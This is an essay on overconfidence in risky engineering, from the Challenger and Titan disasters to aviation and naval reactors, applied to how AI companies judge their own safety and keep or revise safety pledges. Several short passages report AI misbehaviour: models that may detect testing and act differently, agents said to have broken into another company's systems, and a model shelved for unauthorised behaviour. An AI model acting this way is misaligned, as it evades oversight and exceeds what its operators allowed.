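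An AI company is more like the Soviet rocket designers than the Delta designers, because it is in a hurry and each new model can do things that earlier ones could not. If its staff carefully add up every danger they can think of, they will probably still miss a large part of the total risk.

### How success teaches the wrong lesson

By January 1986 NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle, and officials treated each success as evidence that the next flight would be safe. Hamlin found that the risk had hardly changed over this period, because nobody had dealt with its main causes.

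Twenty-four successful flights were far too few to justify the managers' confidence. To support their figure from the flight record alone, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

Risk can also increase while successes continue. In the late 1990s, NASA complied with a safety directive by no longer using Freon to apply insulating foam to the shuttle's fuel tank. More debris then struck the shuttle during launch, and Benjamin and colleagues report that the total risk rose by about 80 per cent. Crews still returned safely for the next several years, until a piece of foam from the tank destroyed Columbia in 2003.

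On several early space shuttle flights, hot gas burned into the O-rings, which engineers had designed not to burn at all. In a test, a ring had failed only when it was cut three times as deep as the damage on one of these flights, and officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. Engineers would call the crack a failure of the design, even though the bridge was still standing.

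He found the same thing in the rules for turbine blades in the main engines. At first, NASA approved an engine for a given running time only if two others had run twice as long without failing, and a crack counted as a failure under the aviation standard it had borrowed. When cracks began to appear, the earliest known one at 1,375 seconds, NASA made that time the limit for all blades, which left no margin. Finally, officials argued that a crack was only a maintenance problem and that a blade had failed only if it broke completely, which meant that no engine had ever failed.

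The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). By her account it went roughly as follows:

1. Engineers found something the design did not allow for.
2. They studied it and found reasons to think it was tolerable.
3. The next flight came back safely, which seemed to confirm the reasons.
4. The damage became part of what everyone expected, and they compared later damage with it instead of with the original design.

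Vaughan spent years studying the records of the Challenger launch and concluded that the engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and that none of them thought they were gambling with lives. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the weather was too cold for the O-rings, but they could not prove it, and their own managers overruled them. If Vaughan is right, people can gradually become reckless without feeling reckless, and asking them whether they are careful will not reveal it.

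In 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley ran experiments in which participants, including NASA staff, read about a manager who had taken questionable shortcuts on a spacecraft project. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and nearly failed but was saved by luck in a third. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one, and much more favourably than the one who failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

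In another of their experiments, people controlled an imaginary Mars rover and decided whether to drive it through bad weather that might wreck it. Those who heard that the rover had come through such weather before were more willing to drive. The researchers had told everyone the chance of failure, and the lucky escapes did not change it, but they made the same odds seem less frightening. Outside such an experiment, it is often reasonable to learn from survival, since a rover that keeps surviving storms may be sturdier than its designers thought. Dillon and Tinsley later found, in work with Matthew Cronin, that near misses could also make people more cautious if something reminded them how close the disaster had come.

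Slovic and colleagues observe that drivers who speed and follow too closely still make trip after trip without an accident, and each trip seems to demonstrate their skill. Guessing the first few coin tosses correctly had a similar effect on students in Langer and Roth's experiment.

### Titan and Fukushima

Stockton Rush, the head of OceanGate, built a submersible called Titan to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. Its hull was partly carbon fibre, an unusual material for such depths. In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, gave him a written list of safety concerns. Rush replied at a meeting that he understood the risk and that diving in Titan would be "one of the safest things I will ever do". OceanGate fired Lochridge. When an expedition leader later urged Rush to have the vessel independently certified, he wrote that he took warnings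 he would kill someone as "a serious personal insult".

OceanGate also defended its decision in public in 2019, arguing that human error causes most accidents at sea, that certifying a hull does little to prevent such errors, and that a company needs a culture of constant attention to safety. Much of that is true. Rush thought his own judgement was a better safeguard than the industry's rules, so he did not think he was compromising safety.

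Titan imploded on June 18, 2023, killing Rush and four other people. In August 2025, the US Coast Guard's board of investigation concluded that the disaster had been preventable, and blamed mainly OceanGate's inadequate process for designing, certifying, maintaining and inspecting the vessel. It found that staff had feared losing their jobs if they raised concerns, and that the company had used intimidation and other tactics to avoid scrutiny by regulators. In July 2022, people aboard Titan had heard a loud bang as it came up from a dive, and its sensors afterwards recorded a change in the hull. OceanGate continued diving without investigating properly.

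Rush piloted Titan himself, so he must have believed in it. But as with the small-business owners who risked their savings, his confidence gave his passengers no evidence about whether the hull would hold.

At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, a whole industry shared the false belief in safety. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the plant's power, and three reactors melted down. In July 2012, a commission set up by Japan's parliament and chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the accident a "profoundly manmade disaster". According to the commission, the plant's owner, TEPCO, and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to flood the site could cut off all its power. In 2008, TEPCO's own staff calculated that a wave of over 15 metres was possible. The plant's defences allowed for about 6 metres, but TEPCO asked for more research instead of raising them.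 Benjamin and colleagues therefore class Fukushima as the only one of the three reactor accidents caused by a known risk, though they acknowledge that others would call the risk underappreciated.

The commission thought that the industry and its regulators had come to take the safety of Japanese plants for granted. New rules would have implied that existing plants were not safe enough, which might have led to lawsuits or shutdowns, so TEPCO and other operators resisted them and the regulators gave way. Kurokawa also blamed habits of obedience in Japanese culture. Critics replied that this let particular people off too lightly, and that regulators in other countries have also grown too close to the industries they oversee. The commission's explanation for the resistance to new rules applies more widely, because a company that has assured the public it is safe will find it embarrassing, and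 perhaps expensive, to look for evidence that it isn't.

### Disasters are chosen because they failed

Accident reports alone cannot show whether a leader's confidence makes disaster more likely, because no commission studies the submersibles that return safely. Suppose that nine in ten leaders of projects that end in disaster were confident, and so were nine in ten leaders of projects that end well. An investigator who saw only the disasters would find confidence in almost every case and might conclude that it caused them, even though knowing which leaders were confident would not have helped predict which projects would fail.

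The same problem affects warnings, because large engineering projects produce many worried memos and investigators look for the ones that turned out to be right. During the Apollo programme, NASA hired General Electric to estimate the chance of landing a man on the moon and bringing him back. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, the estimate was less than 5 per cent, and the experience strengthened NASA's preference for judgement over numerical risk estimates. NASA then landed crews in six attempts out of seven. If the first crew had died, people would now remember General Electric's study as a warning that reckless managers ignored.

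*Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice*, a 1988 Los Angeles Times piece, complained that after the Challenger accident, people went from thinking the shuttle could not fail to talking as if that flight had never had a chance and the earlier ones had been certain to succeed.

Some of the evidence avoids this bias. Hynes and Vanmarcke chose soil engineers by reputation, before anyone knew whose predictions would fail. The Reactor Safety Study made its prediction four years before the first of the three core melts. The rocket figures include successes as well as failures, and of 4,378 launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999, 390 failed. This evidence supports the conclusion that experts tend to underestimate the risks of a new technology, even if most of their projects turn out well. That is a narrower conclusion than the disaster stories seem to support.

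### Where people have earned their confidence

Airlines are the best example of justified confidence. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague calculated in 2024 that a passenger's chance of being killed on a commercial flight worldwide fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, and onboard recorders track what happens, so a bad procedure usually becomes apparent quickly.

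People in aviation also learn from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington flew into a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, and 92 people died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but not TWA's. In 1976 the US government opened a confidential system to which anyone in aviation could report errors and near misses. NASA runs it because pilots did not want to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences.

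Some people in aviation can also stop flights without permission from those who profit from them. A captain can refuse to take off, and regulators can ground a whole type of aircraft. In the United States, a separate agency investigates crashes and is free to blame the regulators. This independence can weaken. Before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, regulators had let Boeing's own employees do much of the plane's safety assessment. The industry's reputation for safety was based on other aircraft, and the MAX's new flight-control software had no track record.

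The US Navy has run nuclear reactors at sea since 1955 and reports more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. This record alone is not enough reason to trust the Navy's reactor safety. If naval reactors melted down as often as commercial ones, about once in 5,000 reactor-years, the Navy would still have had about a 25 per cent chance of avoiding an accident so far. The Navy's working practices are a better reason. Crews report small departures from procedure as well as serious faults, and people outside the crew examine both. A single office is responsible for the reactors from design to disposal, and its director normally serves for eight years, so he can keep a ship out of service even when an admiral wants it back.

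The Navy extended this kind of discipline to the rest of the submarine only after losing 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. The last was the Thresher, which sank with 129 men aboard. The Navy then set up a programme called SUBSAFE, which requires documentary proof that a submarine's hull and critical systems meet the standard before it can dive without restrictions. The Navy has since lost one more submarine, which was not SUBSAFE-certified.

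Feynman described how NASA tested the shuttle's software. After the programmers had checked their own work, a separate group tested it as if they were suspicious customers. NASA treated any error found at that stage as very serious and traced its origin, and the group had found errors only about six times. Managers had recently suggested cutting the tests to save money because the software had such a good record.

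One agency checked its vehicle's software superbly while letting its standards for the same vehicle's seals and turbine blades slip. Similarly, an AI founder who calls his company careful may be thinking of a team that is, such as the one that tests models for knowledge of biological weapons, while another team may be much less careful.

### When confidence deserves belief

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to the question of expert judgement from opposite sides. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors, while Klein admired the instincts of experienced fire commanders. In 2009 they wrote a paper together, subtitled *A Failure to Disagree*, on when to trust an expert's intuition. They agreed on two conditions:

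- The situation must be regular enough for reliable clues to exist.
- The expert must have had plenty of practice, with feedback that shows him quickly and clearly when he is wrong.

They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether he meets these conditions. Anaesthetists mostly meet them, because a patient reacts within minutes. Radiologists get much less feedback, since they may never hear whether the tumour they saw on a scan was really there. Stock pickers have plenty of practice, but share prices are too irregular for them to learn much from it.

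Quick feedback can still mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was known for predicting which of his patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease himself, and he grew more confident in his ability each time a prediction came true.

Judged by these conditions, the overconfident experts had little chance to learn. Soil engineers design embankments to stay up, so they rarely see how high one can be built before it fails. A large tsunami may strike the same coast only once in several centuries. Hardly anyone had experience with Rush's hull material at that depth. The Shuttle managers did get good feedback from burned O-rings, but they had learned to treat it as reassuring.

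A developer of AI models meets both conditions for some judgements. If he predicts that a change in training will make a chatbot ruder, users will tell him within days whether he was right, and he may make hundreds of such predictions in a year. He meets neither condition when he predicts that a system more capable than any so far will not escape his control. He has never seen that happen, and what he learned from the last model may not apply to the next. Good results may even mislead him, as the doctor's did, if a model can detect when he is testing it. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that this is possible. Kahneman and Klein warned that professionals often don't notice when they move from a part of their work where they are expert to one where they aren't.

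These conditions apply to intuition, and a developer could reply that his confidence rests on analysis, just as the Navy learned to run reactors safely at sea without first having meltdowns there. That reply is sound if the analysis is, but his analysis may omit causes, as the mechanics' diagram did. Adding more experts does not necessarily help. Rae and Alexander, in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, point out that consulting several experts by a formal method makes people more confident in a safety analysis, and ask whether it makes the analysis correspondingly more accurate.

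Feynman thought that engineers had good reason to trust a new machine if they had built it from the bottom up, testing the materials first, then each part, then larger assemblies. By the time they ran the whole machine, they would know how it was likely to fail. NASA had designed the shuttle's main engine all at once, so its engineers had to look for the causes of cracks in a finished engine. Developers of large AI models work more like NASA did, training the whole system together without a detailed understanding of its parts and looking for faults afterwards.

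## Predicting one's own restraint under competition

Even a developer who understood his machine completely would have to predict his own behavior. The last of the founders' four beliefs is that their companies will stay careful under pressure, such as when a rival has just released a better model and the safety team wants another month. Psychologists have asked people to predict their own behavior in smaller matters and then compared the predictions with what they did. AI companies have made enough promises since 2023 to allow a rougher comparison between their promises and their actions.

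### Daffodils and donations

People who expect to behave better than their peers may think too badly of others or too well of themselves. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning tried to find out which in a set of studies published in 2000 as *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*. About five weeks before a charity daffodil sale, they asked Cornell University students whether they would buy a flower. Eighty-three per cent said they would, and on average the students predicted that 56 per cent of their peers would. In the end, 43 per cent bought one. The students had overestimated themselves by 40 percentage points and their peers by 13.

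The same pattern appeared with money. Participants who imagined receiving $5 for taking part in a study predicted that they would give $2.44 of it to charity and that other people would give $1.83. People who actually received the $5 gave $1.53.

Epley and Dunning thought that people predict others' behavior from what people usually do, but predict their own from their intentions, which are good. When participants saw how much some earlier people had given, they corrected their predictions about others but barely changed their predictions about themselves.

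A founder's fear that his rivals will cut corners when the race gets close may therefore be a sound forecast, because he bases it on how companies usually behave. His mistake, if any, is to treat his own company as an exception. He could better predict what his company will do by asking what he would expect of a rival with the same investors, bills and promises.

Predicting one's own behaviour can also change it. In 1980 Steven Sherman described a telephone study in Bloomington, Indiana, in which some residents predicted whether they would spend three hours collecting for the American Cancer Society if asked. Nearly half said they would. When someone rang a few days later to ask, 31 per cent of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4 per cent of those who had not. They had overestimated their generosity, and the overestimate seems to have increased it. Later experiments have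 found much smaller effects on average. Even so, a company that publishes a flattering promise may behave better than it would have without one, while falling short of what it promised.

### Walking towards temptation

Restraint bias may do more damage than an ordinary mistaken forecast, because people who trust their self-control take fewer precautions. Loran Nordgren, Frenk van Harreveld and Joop van der Pligt named the bias in 2009. In one of their experiments, students entering or leaving a university cafeteria chose a snack to take away. Anyone who brought it back uneaten a week later could keep it and receive €4. The students who had just eaten picked more tempting snacks than the hungry ones, and 39 per cent brought the snack back, compared with 61 per cent of the hungry students.

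In another experiment, smokers took a bogus test, after which the researchers told some of them, at random, that they had excellent self-control and the others that they had little. Each smoker then chose how much temptation to face while trying to watch the film *Coffee and Cigarettes* without smoking. Leaving the cigarette in another room paid €2, and holding it unlit between the lips for the whole film paid €8, with two steps in between. Those told that their self-control was excellent chose more temptation, and 33 per cent of them smoked, compared with 11 per cent of the others.

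Because the researchers assigned the flattering result at random, this is good evidence that the belief itself led people to expose themselves to temptation. The evidence that it led them to give in is weaker, because there were only about fifty smokers and the difference was roughly half a dozen people. In a further study of smokers trying to quit, the most confident avoided temptation least and were more likely to have relapsed four months later.

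A company can also put itself in a position where restraint will be expensive. Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel, according to Mowshowitz. That is about $45 billion to $64 billion a year, whether or not it trains another model. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes the company telling investors that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. Like the confident smokers who saw little danger in the cigarette, a founder who is sure he could stop will see little danger in such contracts.

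Other arrangements make stopping easier. In June 2026 Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay those computing bills for two or three years. One share entrusted to the founders carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders can't order them to speed up.

### Does a good record make people lax?

Research on moral licensing suggests that people who have behaved well feel entitled to behave worse afterwards. In 2001 Benoît Monin and Dale Miller reported that people were more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job if they had just had a chance to reject sexist statements. In 2009 Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues asked people to write about themselves using either flattering or neutral words, then invited them to give to charity. Those who had used flattering words gave $1.07 on average, compared with $2.71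 for those who had used neutral ones.

Moral licensing would be a concern at any company with a good safety record, but the evidence for it has not held up well. Irene Blanken and colleagues failed three times to replicate Sachdeva's finding. Their 2015 meta-analysis of 91 licensing studies found an average effect size of 0.31, with larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. In 2019, Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott reanalysed the literature with two methods that adjust for missing studies. One reduced the effect to 0.18 and the other to about zero.

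So licensing gives little reason to expect a company's sacrifices to make it careless. A good record could just as easily help keep it careful, since employees and critics can hold it to the standard it set.

### Promises under pressure

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It hoped this would give all its employees a commercial reason to solve safety problems, because solving them would let the company move on to the next model.

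Even in that first version, Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In the October 2024 version, the company wrote that it might lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It would then publicly admit the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026, two and a half years after the first version, it removed the promise to pause alone and made its promise depend on rivals' behaviour. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* describes the new policy, version 3.0, as having two columns, one for what Anthropic unilaterally refuses to do and the other for what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but won't commit to avoiding alone.

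Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead". Amodei later defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The idea of a race to the top partly supports this, since a company that stopped alone would lose much of its influence on the others.

Karnofsky (2024) made a more general defence before the change, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He compared the companies' early commitments to the first rough version of a software product, which a company releases to find out what is wrong with it. He argued that nobody yet knew enough to write polished rules, and that waiting for the research could take decades. He expected companies to revise their commitments often, and advised critics to look at how frequently they did so and whether they resolved the questions they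 had left open. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei and later joined Anthropic himself, so he is hardly neutral, but his argument is reasonable for rules about which tests to run. It is less convincing for the pledge to pause, because a company can tell without decades of research that pausing costs money while its rivals carry on.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a worldwide system for suspending frontier development, on condition that no competitor took advantage. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", since some rival would always refuse. Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), made a moral version of the argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He left open whether it is right to build a deadly technology because one can do it more safely than others, but argued that anyone who does so has an even greater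 duty to change the circumstances that seem to force them into it.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI made its rules depend on what other developers do. In April 2025 it wrote in its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind argued in its 2025 framework that one developer's security measures do much less good if the rest of the field does not adopt them.

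Such a clause can take effect without anybody being especially reckless. Suppose a company has five rivals, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the clause will probably apply. If every company has the same clause, then once one company relaxes its safeguards, all the others are permitted to relax theirs.

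Yet such clauses may also be a sign of self-knowledge. A company that writes one has asked what a business in its position would do, which is how Epley and Dunning's students made their better predictions. A modest promise that the company will keep can protect the public more than an ambitious one that it drops when it matters. The ambitious promise does harm mainly because people rely on it before the company drops it. They may have joined the company because of it, or seen less need for a law.

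In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It said it was dedicating 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date to this problem over the next four years. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's share had never come close to 20 per cent.

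The promise was smaller than it sounded. If a company's computing power doubles every year, 20 per cent of today's total is only 10 per cent of the total a year later, and 2.5 per cent after three years. It was also unclear whether the team was to receive its share evenly or mostly at the end, so OpenAI may have meant to deliver later. But the people meant to use the computing power said they could not get it, and OpenAI never explained why a smaller amount had turned out to be enough. For comparison, Wang and Soni report that about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July 2026. Anthropic had not promised 20 per cent, and the two companies may count different work as safety.

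### Restraint that cost something

The fullest public argument over Anthropic's restraint took place on X in October 2026. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI criticised the company on October 19, and Amodei replied two days later. Each listed nine items, and Mowshowitz presents the two lists together.

Four of Calvin's nine items concerned growth: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, computing deals worth $500 billion, the rising share of AI development that Claude leads, and heavy spending on computing power to speed up AI research. Two concerned rules: Anthropic had given up its unilateral pledge and, alongside its main framework, had written a second, weaker one with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. The last three concerned Anthropic's statements to others: a letter to Congress that played down hacking by Claude, which it later walked back; the remark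 about doing safety "from second place"; and a draft bill it offered Congress that would have overridden parts of state law.

Amodei answered that the first four were ordinary business and began before he had called on the industry to slow down. He defended both changes to the rules, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better. Then he named nine things that he said had cost the company money and made AI safer:

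- support for SB 53, California's AI safety law, at a time when regulation was politically unpopular
- strict safeguards against biological weapons
- the delayed release of Mythos
- an essay calling for stronger policy
- the dispute with the US defence department
- support for controls on exporting chips
- refusing to sell to companies based in China
- detailed reports on its models and their risks
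- a contribution of 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund

He thought his list far outweighed Calvin's, but each man chose his own examples. Epley and Dunning could compare the number of students who bought a daffodil with the number who had said they would. A fair assessment of Anthropic's conduct would have to cover every occasion when care and profit conflicted, including those when the company went ahead and only insiders knew. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were substantial but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Amodei conceded that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each.

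Mythos is the clearest example of what a company gives up by holding a model back. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of cyber defence partners could use them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had therefore held Mythos back for about half the time it was ahead of GLM-5.3.

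Anthropic may also have kept the model from the public partly because it feared lawsuits, lacked the chips to serve millions of users, or wanted the publicity that scarcity brings. But four months is a long time to leave a finished product unsold for publicity, and Anthropic gave defenders access first, as a company worried about hackers would.

The biological safeguards have a different kind of cost, since Anthropic loses revenue every month from any customers who leave because of them. Constantin reports Amodei's remark that the safeguards are strict enough for biologists to joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. But a bioweapon made with Claude's help would also be ruinous for the company.

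An earlier delay was much shorter. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready, might help people make biological weapons. He was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and competitors were rushing to release their own models. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, he told the team to take the time it needed. After nearly a week of tests they decided the model was less capable than they had feared, and released it. Bloomberg's article, excerpted on Readwise, noted that slowing down was effectively what he had promised when he helped found the company. Anthropic kept that promise at an awkward moment, but a delay of less than a week is poor evidence of whether it would accept one of a year.

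The dispute with the defence department peaked in late February 2026, the same week Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The company refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million, and the department then declared it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other government contractors. Anthropic went to court. The refusal also won it admirers, and Claude's app reached the top of Apple's download chart within days. Anthropic could not have relied on that in advance, and a company interested only in money would surely have agreed to those uses, since few customers would ever have known. The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic will bear a loss for a principle. But it concerned what a customer could do with Claude, and did not require Anthropic to develop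 models more slowly than its rivals.

OpenAI's clearest act of restraint did affect its pace. In late September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after its researchers raised safety concerns. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, the company's reason was the need to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI has since cited the decision as an example of how its rules work, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). The decision cost OpenAI the sales of a new flagship just after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, though OpenAI could keep selling the previous Astra.

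OpenAI may have had other motives for holding the model back. Its agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, so a second scandal would have been damaging. Few businesses want an assistant that does things they have forbidden, either. A careless company might therefore have made the same decision to protect its business. The episode shows that OpenAI will hold back a model when its faults are visible and the public is watching, but it doesn't show what the company would do about a danger that customers could not see.

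### Six weeks

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, made the most direct claim to restraint so far. He announced on November 30 that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, in January 2027 instead of November, to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that no particular incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if the safety work was not good enough by January. Smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

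Amodei called a six-week delay substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's revenue can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on the delay's cost. Mowshowitz gives that revenue as $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 45 per cent in three months. If the delay pushed back all later growth by six weeks at that rate, revenue on any given date would be about 16 per cent lower than without the delay, or about $2.6 billion a quarter at the third quarter's level. The true cost must be well below this, because Anthropic still had other models to sell and kept improving them.

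The delay also seems smaller when compared with the company's rate of progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, the models would still have improved about 1.8 times as fast over the year as they had the year before.

Moving staff may prove the larger sacrifice. Over several months Anthropic had moved dozens of technical people, including senior leaders, from teams that make models more capable to safety and security work, and it planned to move more than 100 others. This is a small share of a company of about 5,300 people, but InfoQ reports that it is a considerable proportion of the teams concerned and that the moves are meant to last. InfoQ also reports that Anthropic was holding back some newer models from public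 release until it had better filters against misuse, and had delayed full internal use of another model.

Tech Trenches doubts that the training delay was much of a sacrifice. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see the run begin. On October 26, Anthropic had already told investors that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and it listed the delay as a business risk. New models came out on November 9. After its shares began trading on November 19, Anthropic presented the same delay to the public as leadership. The blogger believes that something was postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but only Anthropic knows by how much.

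The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, but this is very weak evidence that the delay was good for business and therefore no sacrifice. Investors had been able to read about the delay for a month, and index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding the company to its global ones.

Two other motives are harder to rule out. Model weights are the company's most valuable property, so even a founder who cared nothing for the public would want to protect them from thieves. The essay also called for laws that bind every company near the frontier, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Amodei of using safety to burden smaller competitors. Neither motive explains as easily why the company moved staff to alignment work. The announcement is decent evidence that Anthropic will make a moderate sacrifice, but it came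 when the company had money to spare and, in Mowshowitz's judgement, the best product on the market. A company that was behind would find such a sacrifice harder to make.

### A failed forecast or a change of mind

When a company drops a promise, it may have misjudged itself, or it may have learned something. A man who promises in September to run every morning has a good reason to stop if he breaks his leg. But if he stops in January because it is cold, he misjudged himself, since he knew when he made the promise that winter would be cold.

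Anthropic already had rivals when it pledged in 2023 to pause, and the pledge mattered only if pausing would one day put the company at a disadvantage. Dropping it because rivals had not stopped therefore looks like a failure to predict its own behavior. Anthropic's best answer is that it misjudged how others would act. Its "race to the top" theory was that rivals would copy its rules and governments might then enforce them, and several companies did publish frameworks of their own. If Anthropic's leaders wrote down in 2023 that the pledge depended on this, their change of mind in 2026 would be much easier to defend. Either way, they could have been right to drop the pledge, but outsiders should then put less trust in the company's next promise about its own conduct.

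Timing would help distinguish the two explanations. A company that loosens a rule while still far from the rule's limit has less reason to deceive itself than one that loosens it when the rule would block a profitable model. Dated internal documents could show whether the argument against the rule came before the model that would have violated it.

The direction of the changes would also help show whether a company is revising its rules because it is learning. If it is, it should sometimes find that the rules were too weak and tighten them, even to its own disadvantage. In version 3.0 Anthropic added regular reports on the risks of its models, and it later delayed training though nothing still required it to. Both count in its favour, though a report is a much smaller burden than a pause. A series of revisions that each made the next release easier would suggest that the company was changing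 its rules for some other reason.

It also matters whether a company admits the change. Anthropic published its new policy with its reasons, which others could then criticise. OpenAI did not announce that it had reconsidered the 20 per cent, so there is no argument to assess, and a failure to follow through is the simpler explanation. Unwritten promises are harder to judge because no text shows what was promised. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, believed that it had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which did advance the frontier. Some employees have since said that holding back was a priority at the time and not a commitment, and neither account can be proved.

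In November, Amodei made his largest promise about his own conduct, which has yet to be tested. He wrote that he thinks AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice if he is wrong, or why he would then stop. The forecast that he would notice may be the weaker of the two, because a founder who never comes to believe differently can keep his word without ever stopping. Amodei could make the promise testable by listing now the results that would change his mind and exactly what the company would then stop doing.

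Anthropic's restraint will face a smaller test sooner. If its safety work is still unfinished in January while competitors are releasing new models, delaying training again would hurt it commercially and would be good evidence of restraint. If training begins on the new date, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the company finished the work or decided to stop waiting for it.

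## Outside evidence on how careful the AI companies are

To compare how careful the AI companies are, an outsider has to set aside the companies' opinions of themselves, and most of the evidence that would settle the comparison is private. But outside graders have scored the companies on what is public. Some of the companies also had accidents in 2026, which are in some ways better evidence because each was an unplanned test of a company's belief in its own control.

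### Grades for nine companies

The best-known comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology. The fourth edition came out in July and was still the current one in early December.

Seven people graded the companies, most of them academics who study AI safety or governance, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley. One grader, Sneha Revanur, founded the advocacy group Encode. Nathan Calvin of Encode later argued with Amodei over Anthropic's record. The graders read evidence collected up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six domains, and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. They could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 points and an F as zero.

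| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The last column covers each company's plans, research and internal controls for AI that could match or surpass people.

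Anthropic scored highest, which partly supports its founders' view of their rivals. Its score was four times xAI's, but only 0.38 points above OpenAI's and 1.34 points short of an A. On existential safety, the domain closest to what the founders say they fear, Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+, and the graders called the whole industry's efforts "entirely inadequate".

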